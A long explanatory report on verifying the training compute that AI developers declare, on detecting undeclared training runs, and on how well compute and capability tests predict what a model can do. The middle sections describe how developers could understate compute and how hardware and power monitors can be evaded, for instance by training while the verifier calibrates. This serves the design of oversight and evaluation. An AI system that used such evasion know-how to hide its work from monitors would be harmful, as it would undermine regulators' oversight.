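If a developer's hardware and parameter estimates differ by more than a factor of 10, Erben and colleagues would treat the gap as evidence of non-compliance. This margin is generous, since an honest estimate may be off by 30% and two honest estimates of one run can differ by a factor of 2. If the gap is a factor of 2 to 10, the regulator has good reason to ask for the inputs behind each estimate but can't conclude that the developer broke the rules.

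A more basic weakness of the comparison is that both numbers come from the developer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. That takes 3e25 FLOP, or about 20.8 million hours on chips that average 4e14 operations a second. The developer tells the regulator that it used 13 trillion tokens and 5.4 million chip hours. Both methods then give 7.8e24 FLOP, so the estimates agree. An outsider with access to the model could count its parameters but not its training tokens.

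Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing declared figures can't detect fraudulent reporting, and that confirming a figure directly would require access to the hardware. The comparison is still worth making because it catches honest mistakes, such as leaving out a stage of training or counting the inactive parameters of a mixture-of-experts model.

They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That can only prompt further questions, since better data or algorithms could also explain the strong performance.

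### Checking against energy use

A regulator could make a third estimate from the electricity that the chips used. As a worked example, assume that an H100 averages 4e14 operations a second, about 40% of its peak, and that it draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and the cooling. For a run of 1e25 FLOP:

1e25 ÷ 4e14 = 2.5e10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip hours

6.9 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 9.7 GWh

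The dishonest developer with the 3e25 run would have used about 29 GWh. To pass this off as a run of 7.8e24, it would have to claim that its chips ran at about 10% of their peak speed, when 20% to 60% is normal for language models. A reliable energy figure would therefore expose the nearly fourfold understatement.

The check wouldn't expose a smaller understatement. A developer whose chips reached 40% of their peak could report half the true total and claim 20%. A developer whose chips reached 60% could make the same claim and report a third of the true total. The 1.4 kW average is also uncertain. If the real average could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.8 kW, and utilization anywhere from 20% to 60%, then 9.7 GWh is compatible with any total from 3.8e24 to 2.1e25, and the regulator can't tell whether the model is above or below 1e25.

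Most of this uncertainty would remain even with better meters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, explains that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's computing speed from outside measurements. Chips use power for arithmetic and for moving data, and lose some through leakage. A faster clock raises power use by more than it raises speed. Recomputation also uses power, but the Commission leaves it out of the compute total.

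Baker and colleagues think a verifier might be able to model the relationship accurately for a given type of workload, but a developer might lie about the type of workload. The verifier may therefore have several possible operation counts, such as one if the chip was training a model and another if it was answering users. The developer would then have to produce the results of one of those workloads.

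The usefulness of an energy figure as a check also depends on who supplied it and what it covers. A figure in the developer's own documentation is just another declaration, while a utility's meter usually covers a whole site. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine a developer who owns a data centre and says that 20% of its compute goes to training and 80% to serving users, when the entire facility is training one model. The site's electricity bill would be correct, but it would not show that the developer had understated the run's compute by a factor of 5.

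### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These companies already record each customer's usage for billing and performance monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using such records to enforce US limits on what restricted customers may rent. Twice a year, the cloud company would calculate each customer's total compute with the hardware formula and report it to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. The number of chips and the hours would then come from the cloud company rather than the developer.

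Billing records are most useful for ruling things out. Even at its full 16-bit peak, which no training run reaches, an H100 would need 2.8 million hours to do 1e25 operations. A customer who rented fewer hours than that can't have crossed the threshold on those chips in that format. (With 8-bit numbers the limit is about 1.4 million hours.)

For larger customers, utilisation is again the main unknown. At 20% to 60% utilisation, 5.4 million hours could amount to between 3.8e24 and 1.15e25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues say that the provider's data on traffic within and between chips would give a better estimate. Either estimate is an upper limit on the training run's compute, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work.

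The regulator therefore also needs to know what the customer was doing. Using tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for weeks suggests a large training run. Software can also sort workloads by features such as power use, network traffic and memory traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That is accurate enough for a first screening, but a regulator can't infer from results on a research dataset how well the software would do against a customer who was disguising the work.

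Developers can split a run among several cloud providers so that no single provider's records show all the compute used. Cloud records are also weaker evidence when the developer and the provider belong to the same company, because the provider's figure is then not independent.

The legal obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get help from countries such as the United States. They also consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives the regulator authority to obtain cloud providers' data. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof of its figure, though the provider could refuse. Honest developers could use the scheme to support their figures, but it would not catch dishonest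 developers, because they would not ask for the records.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

A regulator looking for undeclared runs has to start from the people who could have carried them out. Governments could require cloud companies to identify anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute, just as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The cloud company would record who owns the customer and what the compute is for. In 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required American cloud companies to identify and report foreign customers who used their chips to train highly capable models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A full European scheme would have the same jurisdiction problem as cloud records.

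The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter version, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Compute providers would check for that notification before granting access to the chips. The board considers this technically feasible, although the politics may be difficult.

Customer identification doesn't cover developers who own their chips, so regulators could also keep a register of large clusters. They could draw on public announcements (Meta said it was buying 350,000 H100s), compulsory reports from owners, and sales reports from chip vendors. The American order required owners to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 1e20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches the EU threshold of 1e25 FLOP in three days. About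 3,200 H100s can reach it in 90 days, so to cover every run above the threshold, the register would have to include clusters about a thirtieth of the American minimum size.

Governments could look for unregistered clusters with satellite images, heat sensing and electricity data. Erben and colleagues think such unilateral monitoring may be too intrusive except as a last resort against high-risk actors suspected of persistent fraud.

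In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips over tracking buildings. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a violator might split a run among clusters of about 5,000 chips, each too small to stand out. The chip supply chain is more concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

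The other way to find out about a hidden run is for an employee to report it. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and staff at cloud companies may also notice signs of a hidden run. EU law already protects people who report breaches of EU rules, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues leave open whether this is enough.

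Encrypted messages are little use to a whistleblower whose computer or office is under government surveillance. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier keep a secure building near the developer's offices, and that the developer regularly send various relevant employees there for short private meetings. Because all of these employees go, the visits don't reveal who reported something. A whistleblower doesn't have to know that a violation took place, because the verifier may be able to spot a conflict between the developer's declaration and what the employee knows. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but its success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

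### Signed receipts from the hardware

The chips themselves could produce the evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which would count the AI chip's operations and attach a signed receipt to its results. Other guarantee processors could combine receipts from several chips into one that gives the total number of operations. The final receipt could confirm that a model took less than 1e25 FLOP without disclosing the exact total or anything about the model's design.

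Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so the count has to avoid including the same operations twice. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true total is 3,000. In their design, each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed. When new data arrives, the processor takes the higher value for each chip from the incoming list and its own. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

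A developer could still hide compute used in an earlier run by passing off that run's output as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that either an auditor could inspect the data and record a digital fingerprint of it, or the system could accept only data whose fingerprint was recorded months earlier. They calculate that if the hardware stopped every run at 1e26 FLOP and imposed a three-month delay, reaching 1e27 FLOP by restarting would take at least 30 months.

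These receipts would not follow the Commission's counting rule. They would include every operation that could have influenced the model, which might include training a teacher model, which the Commission excludes. They could also miss work that the Commission counts. If one chip generates and rejects a batch of synthetic samples and sends nothing on, its operations don't appear on any other chip's list. A regulator would have to adjust either the rule or the receipts.

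Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could train several smaller models separately and combine them outside the protected hardware. The guarantee processors could not easily detect that each model was part of a larger system. They suggest that regulators look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

### Accounting for a whole data centre

Receipts could also help show that a developer did not carry out a large undeclared run in a known data centre. Under this method, known as compute accounting, the developer would produce receipts for everything the chips did in a given period, and the total would have to match what the data centre could have done in that time.

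Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s, which gives 43.2 million chip hours over 90 days. The operator has receipts for 25 million hours of serving users, 5.6 million for the declared run of 8e24 FLOP, 9 million for experiments and 2 million idle, leaving 1.6 million hours unexplained. Even at full 16-bit speed, those hours provide only 5.7e24 FLOP, too little to hide a 16-bit run of 1e25 FLOP. But at 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours from five such data centres would together be enough for that run.

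Baker and colleagues also describe how a verifier could account for compute without guarantee processors, using meters that count the hours when chips were active. In one version, the verifier confirms how many operations the declared work needed and credits the developer with the hours an efficient operator would have taken. If the verifier assumes 60% utilisation, it credits 3.7 million hours for the 8e24 FLOP run. An honest developer that achieved only 40% then has 1.9 million hours it can't explain. If the verifier assumes 40% instead, a developer that secretly achieved 60% has 1.9 million spare hours, enough for 4e24 FLOP of hidden training. Baker and colleagues suggest offering honest developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

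Confirming the operations in the declared work is a different task, which the verifier could do by rerunning parts of the work on a separate cluster that both sides trust. Rerunning would also help check an ordinary declared total, because an auditor who reran a sample of the training on the same kind of hardware could measure utilisation instead of guessing it.

Two recent experiments help show whether a meter could catch an operator who trains a model while claiming to serve users. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current and fitted a statistical model to the permitted work, which was idling and inference (running a finished model). The resulting monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even across five attempts to disguise it. When the operator alternated hidden training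 with declared inference, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within about three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day and would have to look for patterns across many chips. Kimpson also found that an operator can defeat the monitor by training a model while the verifier is recording what permitted work looks like. The monitor can then miss hidden training later.

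In the second experiment, which used only simulated data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating rhythm of training steps in a whole facility's power use. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight hiding strategies, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step was effective. At its strongest, this strategy hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, the strategy also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

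This kind of meter could expose a developer that falsely claims 80% of its data centre is serving users. It would not measure total compute, so a developer that openly trains a model could still understate how much compute the training used.

### What exists and what is only designed

Billing systems and electricity meters exist, and cloud companies already hold much of the data a regulator would want. Signed software records exist in a basic form. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that runs a training job and issues a signed record of the data, settings and resulting model, which others can use to check for later changes. The prototype handles small models for tables and images, but not large language models.

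*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) sets out what such a record could contain for language models, including the type of chip, the start and end times and a fingerprint of the training logs. Its list omits the number of chips, which the hardware formula requires. A signature proves only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, so a record with a false start time will pass the check if the developer signs it.

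Newer AI chips have a secure mode called confidential computing, which can provide evidence that a chip is running the software its owner claims. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were building training records based on this kind of security in 2025.

The complete guarantee processor, with its enclosure and its system for counting operations across a cluster, is only a design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a manufacturer built it into new chips, those chips would replace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster, and Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in under two years. The experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed widely about developing hardware good enough for use between states. The most optimistic estimated that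 it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to monitor the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world rather than the chips themselves. It doesn't cover undeclared chips, so someone would still have to find those by other means.

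### Verification between rival states

Much of this research assumes that the party under inspection is a government. That makes everything harder, because a state can pressure its utilities and cloud companies to falsify their records, and it can tamper with chips before they leave the factory. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend six largely independent kinds of evidence:

- security features inside the chips;
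- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power and other physical signals;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. The first three need substantial research before they can withstand a determined state. The other three could start with relatively little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work.

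Even once the hardware is finished, rival states would need to trust how it was made. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose international supervision of the factories and a register of chips and data centres. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. A model thief might need only one compromised device, which inspectors would have a one in a thousand chance of picking.

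Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would require governments to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. The same inspection is a much smaller request when a company submits a safety case to its own regulator.

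## What training compute shows about capability

A regulator who confirms that a model took 8e24 FLOP to train knows how much arithmetic went into it. Lawmakers and developers want the number because they take it as a sign of what the model can do. In the invented cyber safety case, the developer ran only a short series of tests because the model's training compute was below 1e25 FLOP. That choice is sound only if models below that threshold are less dangerous.

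### The argument from compute to capability

The argument for compute thresholds has four premises: more training compute makes a model more capable, the developer knows the total before release, outsiders can check it, and large totals cost so much that a threshold does not affect small developers. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) and the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* each defend a version of this argument.

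The premise about capability relies on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many training runs. Researchers find that a model's loss, its error when it predicts text it hasn't seen, falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, in which larger runs tended to reach a lower loss.

A safety case has to rule out specific abilities, and compute predicts these less well than it predicts loss. Erben and colleagues report a weak correlation between compute and performance averaged over many tasks, and they don't consider compute a reliable predictor for any single task. Abilities can also appear abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2e22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides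 gradual progress. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate because, for instance, an intruder either gets into a network or doesn't.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues give a good example in their response to her. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers then raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on synthetic data, which used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so the example is stronger evidence against using compute to measure a single skill than against using it to measure general ability.

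The premise that compute can be estimated before training is stronger. A developer can multiply its planned parameters by its planned tokens before training starts, and can then secure its systems against theft before the model exists. Capability tests cannot give this early warning because they need a model to test. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers know this once they commit the chips, at most two weeks before pre-training starts. The drawback is that the regulator receives a compute estimate before there is a model to examine, so it can do little to assess the risk. A developer that updates one model continuously may also never reach a clear point at which it commits the chips.

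Heim adds that outside checks of compute need little precision, because each generation of models has taken roughly ten times the compute of the last. That is true for a model far above the threshold, but not for one near it, such as a model at 8e24 FLOP. Heim also considers compute harder to game than a test score, because a developer can lower a model's benchmark score without weakening the model, but usually can't cut its training compute without weakening it. This protection weakens over several years, because a threshold gives developers an incentive to find methods that get more capability out of each operation.

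Erben and colleagues estimate that a training run of 1e25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. At 40% utilisation, such a run takes 6.9 million H100 hours, which would cost about $12 million at Heim's price of $1.80 an hour. Most academic groups could not afford either sum. But the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a $7 million run would cost $3.8 million two years later, and more developers could afford it.

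Defenders of thresholds concede most of these objections but reply that a threshold is only a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. What happens to those models depends on the results of that examination. Heim compares compute thresholds to vehicle weight limits, which are also an imperfect way to determine which rules apply.

This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a false alarm leads to some unnecessary testing, but a weaker one to the complaint that they miss dangerous models. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, and Erben and colleagues rely heavily on that power. But the Commission would first have to find out about the model, from its scientific panel or elsewhere, because the compute rule wouldn't require the developer to report it.

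### Thresholds in law

The EU's 1e25 FLOP rule creates only a presumption about capability. A model above the threshold "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*, online copy), but developers may contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

The lower figure of 1e23 FLOP is a looser criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls it indicative and says that a narrow model above it may not qualify, while a versatile model below it may.

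A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't estimate the original's training compute and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 1e25 FLOP, or about 3.3e24 FLOP.

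The main American thresholds are ten times the EU's main one. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, used 1e26 operations for most models and 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Large developers of such models must publish a safety framework and face penalties of up to $1 million for violating it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

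New York's RAISE Act also uses 1e26 operations. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 added a $100 million cost threshold and covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A model trained with 5e25 FLOP would therefore fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk but not under either state's definition of a frontier model.

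Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the EU threshold when technological change requires it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, according to the same report. The threshold seems unchanged by the summer's amendments to the Act, since the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 1e25 in September.

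### Effective compute and the choice of rate

A fixed threshold gradually comes to mean something different, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Effective compute is an attempt to correct for this. If algorithms become r times as efficient each year, a run of C operations carried out t years after a reference date has an effective compute of:

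E = C × r^t

Dividing instead of multiplying gives the compute that a later developer needs to match an older model. A capability that took 1e25 FLOP at the reference date takes 1e25 ÷ r^t. The results depend heavily on r:

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed two years later to match a 1e25 model | Years until 1e23 FLOP is enough | Effective compute of an 8e24 run two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
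| 3 times | 1.1e24 | 4.2 | 7.2e25 |
| 6 times | 2.8e23 | 2.6 | 2.9e26 |
| 16 times | 3.9e22 | 1.7 | 2.0e27 |

The highest rate is about five times the lowest, and compounded over two years, the resulting compute estimates differ by a factor of 28. At a rate of 16 times a year, a model as capable as one that triggered the EU's systemic-risk rules two years earlier would fall below the EU's lower compute threshold and might not count as a general-purpose model.

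The rate of 3 is close to published estimates for pre-training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling compute every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 work Erben and colleagues draw on, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Matching a 1e25 FLOP model two years later would take 3.0e24 FLOP at the slow end of that interval and 3.6e23 FLOP at the fast end, an eightfold difference.

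Rates like 6 and 16 become plausible if the calculation includes gains made after pre-training. Heim estimated that post-training methods can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Suppose developers make one such gain over two years and also improve pre-training threefold each year. Capability per operation then rises 45- to 180-fold, or about 7 to 13 times a year. This calculation is rough. The gain may be much larger for mathematics than for hacking, and developers may not be able to repeat it in the next two years.

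A better, more direct way to measure gains in training efficiency is to train models with the old recipe and the new one and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. Erben and colleagues say that this costs too much for frontier models, and they ask whether regulators could fund targeted experiments of their own. They also say that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A constant yearly rate of improvement is therefore a simplification, even when the average is right.

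Heim opposes writing effective compute into law. Somebody would have to choose the score that defines equal capability, and test loss, benchmarks and usefulness in real work would give different rates. The regulator would also have to wait until the model was finished, losing the advantage of knowing the total in advance. Publishing the figure could also reveal a company's algorithmic progress to competitors. Heim recommends raw compute for regulation, with regular reviews, and effective compute for companies' internal decisions. That division seems sensible, but a company that relies on effective compute in a safety case should state the rate, the score behind it and the reference date. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether an 8e24 run corresponds to 7.2e25 or 2.0e27 of effective compute.

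Efficiency gains are an argument for lowering the legal threshold, but Erben and colleagues want to raise it to 1e26. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can examine only so many and society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. To keep pace with the largest training runs, the threshold would have to rise four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a model just below the threshold in two years would have 144 to 225 times as much effective compute as a model just below it today. That may be acceptable for a regulator who wants to see the most advanced models early, but it is useless for an inability argument, which needs a threshold that stays at the same level of capability.

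### Why the link has weakened

Developers can now improve a model's answers without further training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and software can also have a model produce many answers and choose the best. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, writing 1,000 tokens takes about 1e14 operations, and writing 100,000 takes about 1e16. The extra computation may produce a far better answer, but it does not change the training total. Erben and colleagues do not count this computation toward the threshold because it happens after the developer has trained the model. That is reasonable for an accounting rule, but it means that systems with identical compute figures can differ considerably in ability.

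Heavy post-training has a similar effect. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 gained far more in reasoning than post-training's 20% share of its budget would suggest. The EU's rule for modified models could miss such a gain. Post-training that takes 20% of total compute uses a quarter as much as the 80% spent on pre-training. Another company could therefore do that much post-training on a finished model and stay below the rule's one-third criterion while greatly improving the model's reasoning.

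Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because the Commission's counting rule excludes the teacher model's training compute from the student's total. Technology's Legal Edge instead interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute towards distilled and compressed versions, so these remain general-purpose models if the original was one. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the annex's exemption for parent models.

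Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI apparently put more effort into post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still stronger on most tests, so ranking the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI did not publish the training compute for either model, and Epoch AI expected it to return to larger training runs.

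Erben and colleagues warned in the JRC study that compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if developers kept reusing base models and improving them with post-training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this at the time, but GPT-5 is at least a partial sign. It is weaker evidence against a filter at 1e25 FLOP, because both models were probably above that threshold and would have been caught. A coarse filter can still be useful despite cases like this, but they refute the argument that one model must be safer than another because it took less compute.

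### When developers test again

Developers also use compute to decide when earlier test results are out of date. Retesting after every small update would take too much time, so companies set a threshold for retesting, such as a given increase in effective compute since the last full round of tests. They aim to set it low enough that they retest before a dangerous ability appears.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. When a developer calculates that it has reached the compute threshold depends on how fast it assumes algorithms are improving. If successive models use the same raw compute and improve only through better algorithms, effective compute quadruples in 15 months when algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, in 9 months when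 it grows sixfold, and in 6 months when it grows sixteenfold. A developer that assumes too low a rate will test too late, and it won't be able to detect the error from its compute logs. The time limit is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on the assumed rate.

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was how often the company committed to repeat its tests. For full marks, a framework had to set the frequency both by time and by growth in effective compute, with reasons for the choice.

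| Company | Score for test frequency |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% |
| Naver | 90% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Magic | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% |
| OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere | 0% |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised a new evaluation at least every six months. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, so an outsider could not have predicted from their published policies when their next tests were due.

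The grades measure what companies wrote down, not how well they tested. OpenAI scored 0% for frequency but 90%, the highest mark, for explaining how it brings out a model's full ability. Anthropic's 100% is for a policy it has since rewritten. The score also doesn't show that a fourfold trigger is the right size. That depends on how much effective compute separates a harmless model from a dangerous one, and Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that nobody can yet predict this.

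Stelling and colleagues also graded whether companies explained how they allow for improvements after training, such as better tools or further fine-tuning. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each, and seven companies again scored 10% or less. This gap matters more as training compute becomes a poorer guide to capability. Giving an existing model ten times as long to reason doesn't change its training compute, so a trigger based on training compute alone won't fire.

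## Capability estimates and how far they can move

Training compute is a poor guide to any particular skill, so a developer who wants to argue that a model can't do something has to test it. The result is a capability estimate, such as the 1% success rate in the invented cyber safety case. These estimates describe a model under a particular test, but people tend to quote them without describing the test, as if they were fixed properties of the model like its parameter count. In June 2026, estimates for a single model ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how the testers scored some of its attempts.

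### How testers arrive at a number

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a test much like the one in the invented safety case. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

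That "3 of 10" depends on several decisions, beginning with the choice of tasks. The network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm, so AISI can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Testers also have to decide which skills to cover. AISI noted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking. A low score in one area is therefore weak evidence about the others.

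The next step is elicitation, in which AISI's testers try different prompts and settings, fine-tune the model, get around its safeguards, and build a harness for it. They also set a token budget, which for this network was 100 million tokens per attempt.

Scoring can be all-or-nothing or give partial credit. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack 30% of the time, but on average it completed 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. An all-or-nothing score would rate it the same as a model that couldn't get past the first step. AISI uses other language models to grade written answers with experts' marking schemes, and calibrates them against human graders.

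Finally, the testers turn the raw results into a general statement, usually with a confidence interval or a fitted curve. They can overestimate a model's capability if they tune the harness on the same tasks they later use to score the model, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

### Why a safety case needs an upper bound

A typical score is enough to rank models on a leaderboard. If every model gets the same mediocre harness, all the scores will be too low, but the order may still be right. But a developer making an inability argument needs to know the most that anyone could get out of the model. In the cyber example, the release stays within the developer's limit only while attackers succeed less than 5% of the time. A 1% success rate from testers who had only a week is little evidence that attackers will stay below 5%.

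Most of what goes wrong in a capability test lowers the score: weak tools, too little time, a refusal, a task that nobody could complete. In an inability argument, all of these look like safety. A careless developer therefore gets a more reassuring number than a careful one, and gets it more cheaply. (For a monitor's recall it is the other way round, and the safety case needs a lower bound.)

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly distinguishes comparing models from making claims about what a model can do. For comparisons, it recommends fixed tasks, scoring and budgets, with a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses. For capability claims, it recommends the strongest set-up that a capable user might reasonably have. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the report should call the result a lower bound. Mythos Preview's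 performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so its 30% result is a lower bound.

AISI admitted in its early lessons that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the capability ceiling available to a well-motivated attacker. Nobody has a formula for that ceiling, although formulas exist for the part of the uncertainty that comes from chance.

### What ten attempts can show

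If a model succeeds in a share p of n independent attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 3 successes in 10, this gives 11% to 60%. Textbooks often teach a simpler interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it works badly for small samples. If all ten attempts fail, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed.

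AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model) of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Its interval is 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a 37% chance of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally good. Another simulated network, Cooling Tower, provided better evidence of a real improvement. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully without the release of a new model, so the name "Mythos Preview" in a safety case wouldn't be enough to identify the version tested.

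An inability argument usually starts from zero successes. If the true success rate is r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)^n. For 30 failures, that chance falls to 5% when r is about 10%, so 30 failures are still consistent with a success rate of roughly 10%. In the cyber example, a 10% rate would mean $20 million a year in expected damage, twice the developer's limit. The developer needs 59 straight failures to show, by the same standard, that the rate is below the break-even 5%.

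Those calculations assume independent attempts, but the invented developer made all 300 of its attempts against one simulated network. Models are often consistent on a given task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts at the same task therefore give little information about other tasks.

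Suppose the developer had instead built ten networks and tried each one 30 times, again without success. If the ten were a random sample of real networks, the model might still be able to break into up to 26% of them. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 different networks. Nobody is likely to build that many, so the 1% estimate has to depend partly on an argument that the one network is typical, or easier to break into than most.

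The developer's 1% success rate is per attempt, but the developer multiplied it by the number of people who attack. If each person tries ten times and the tries are independent, each person has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once, and expected damage is about $19 million.

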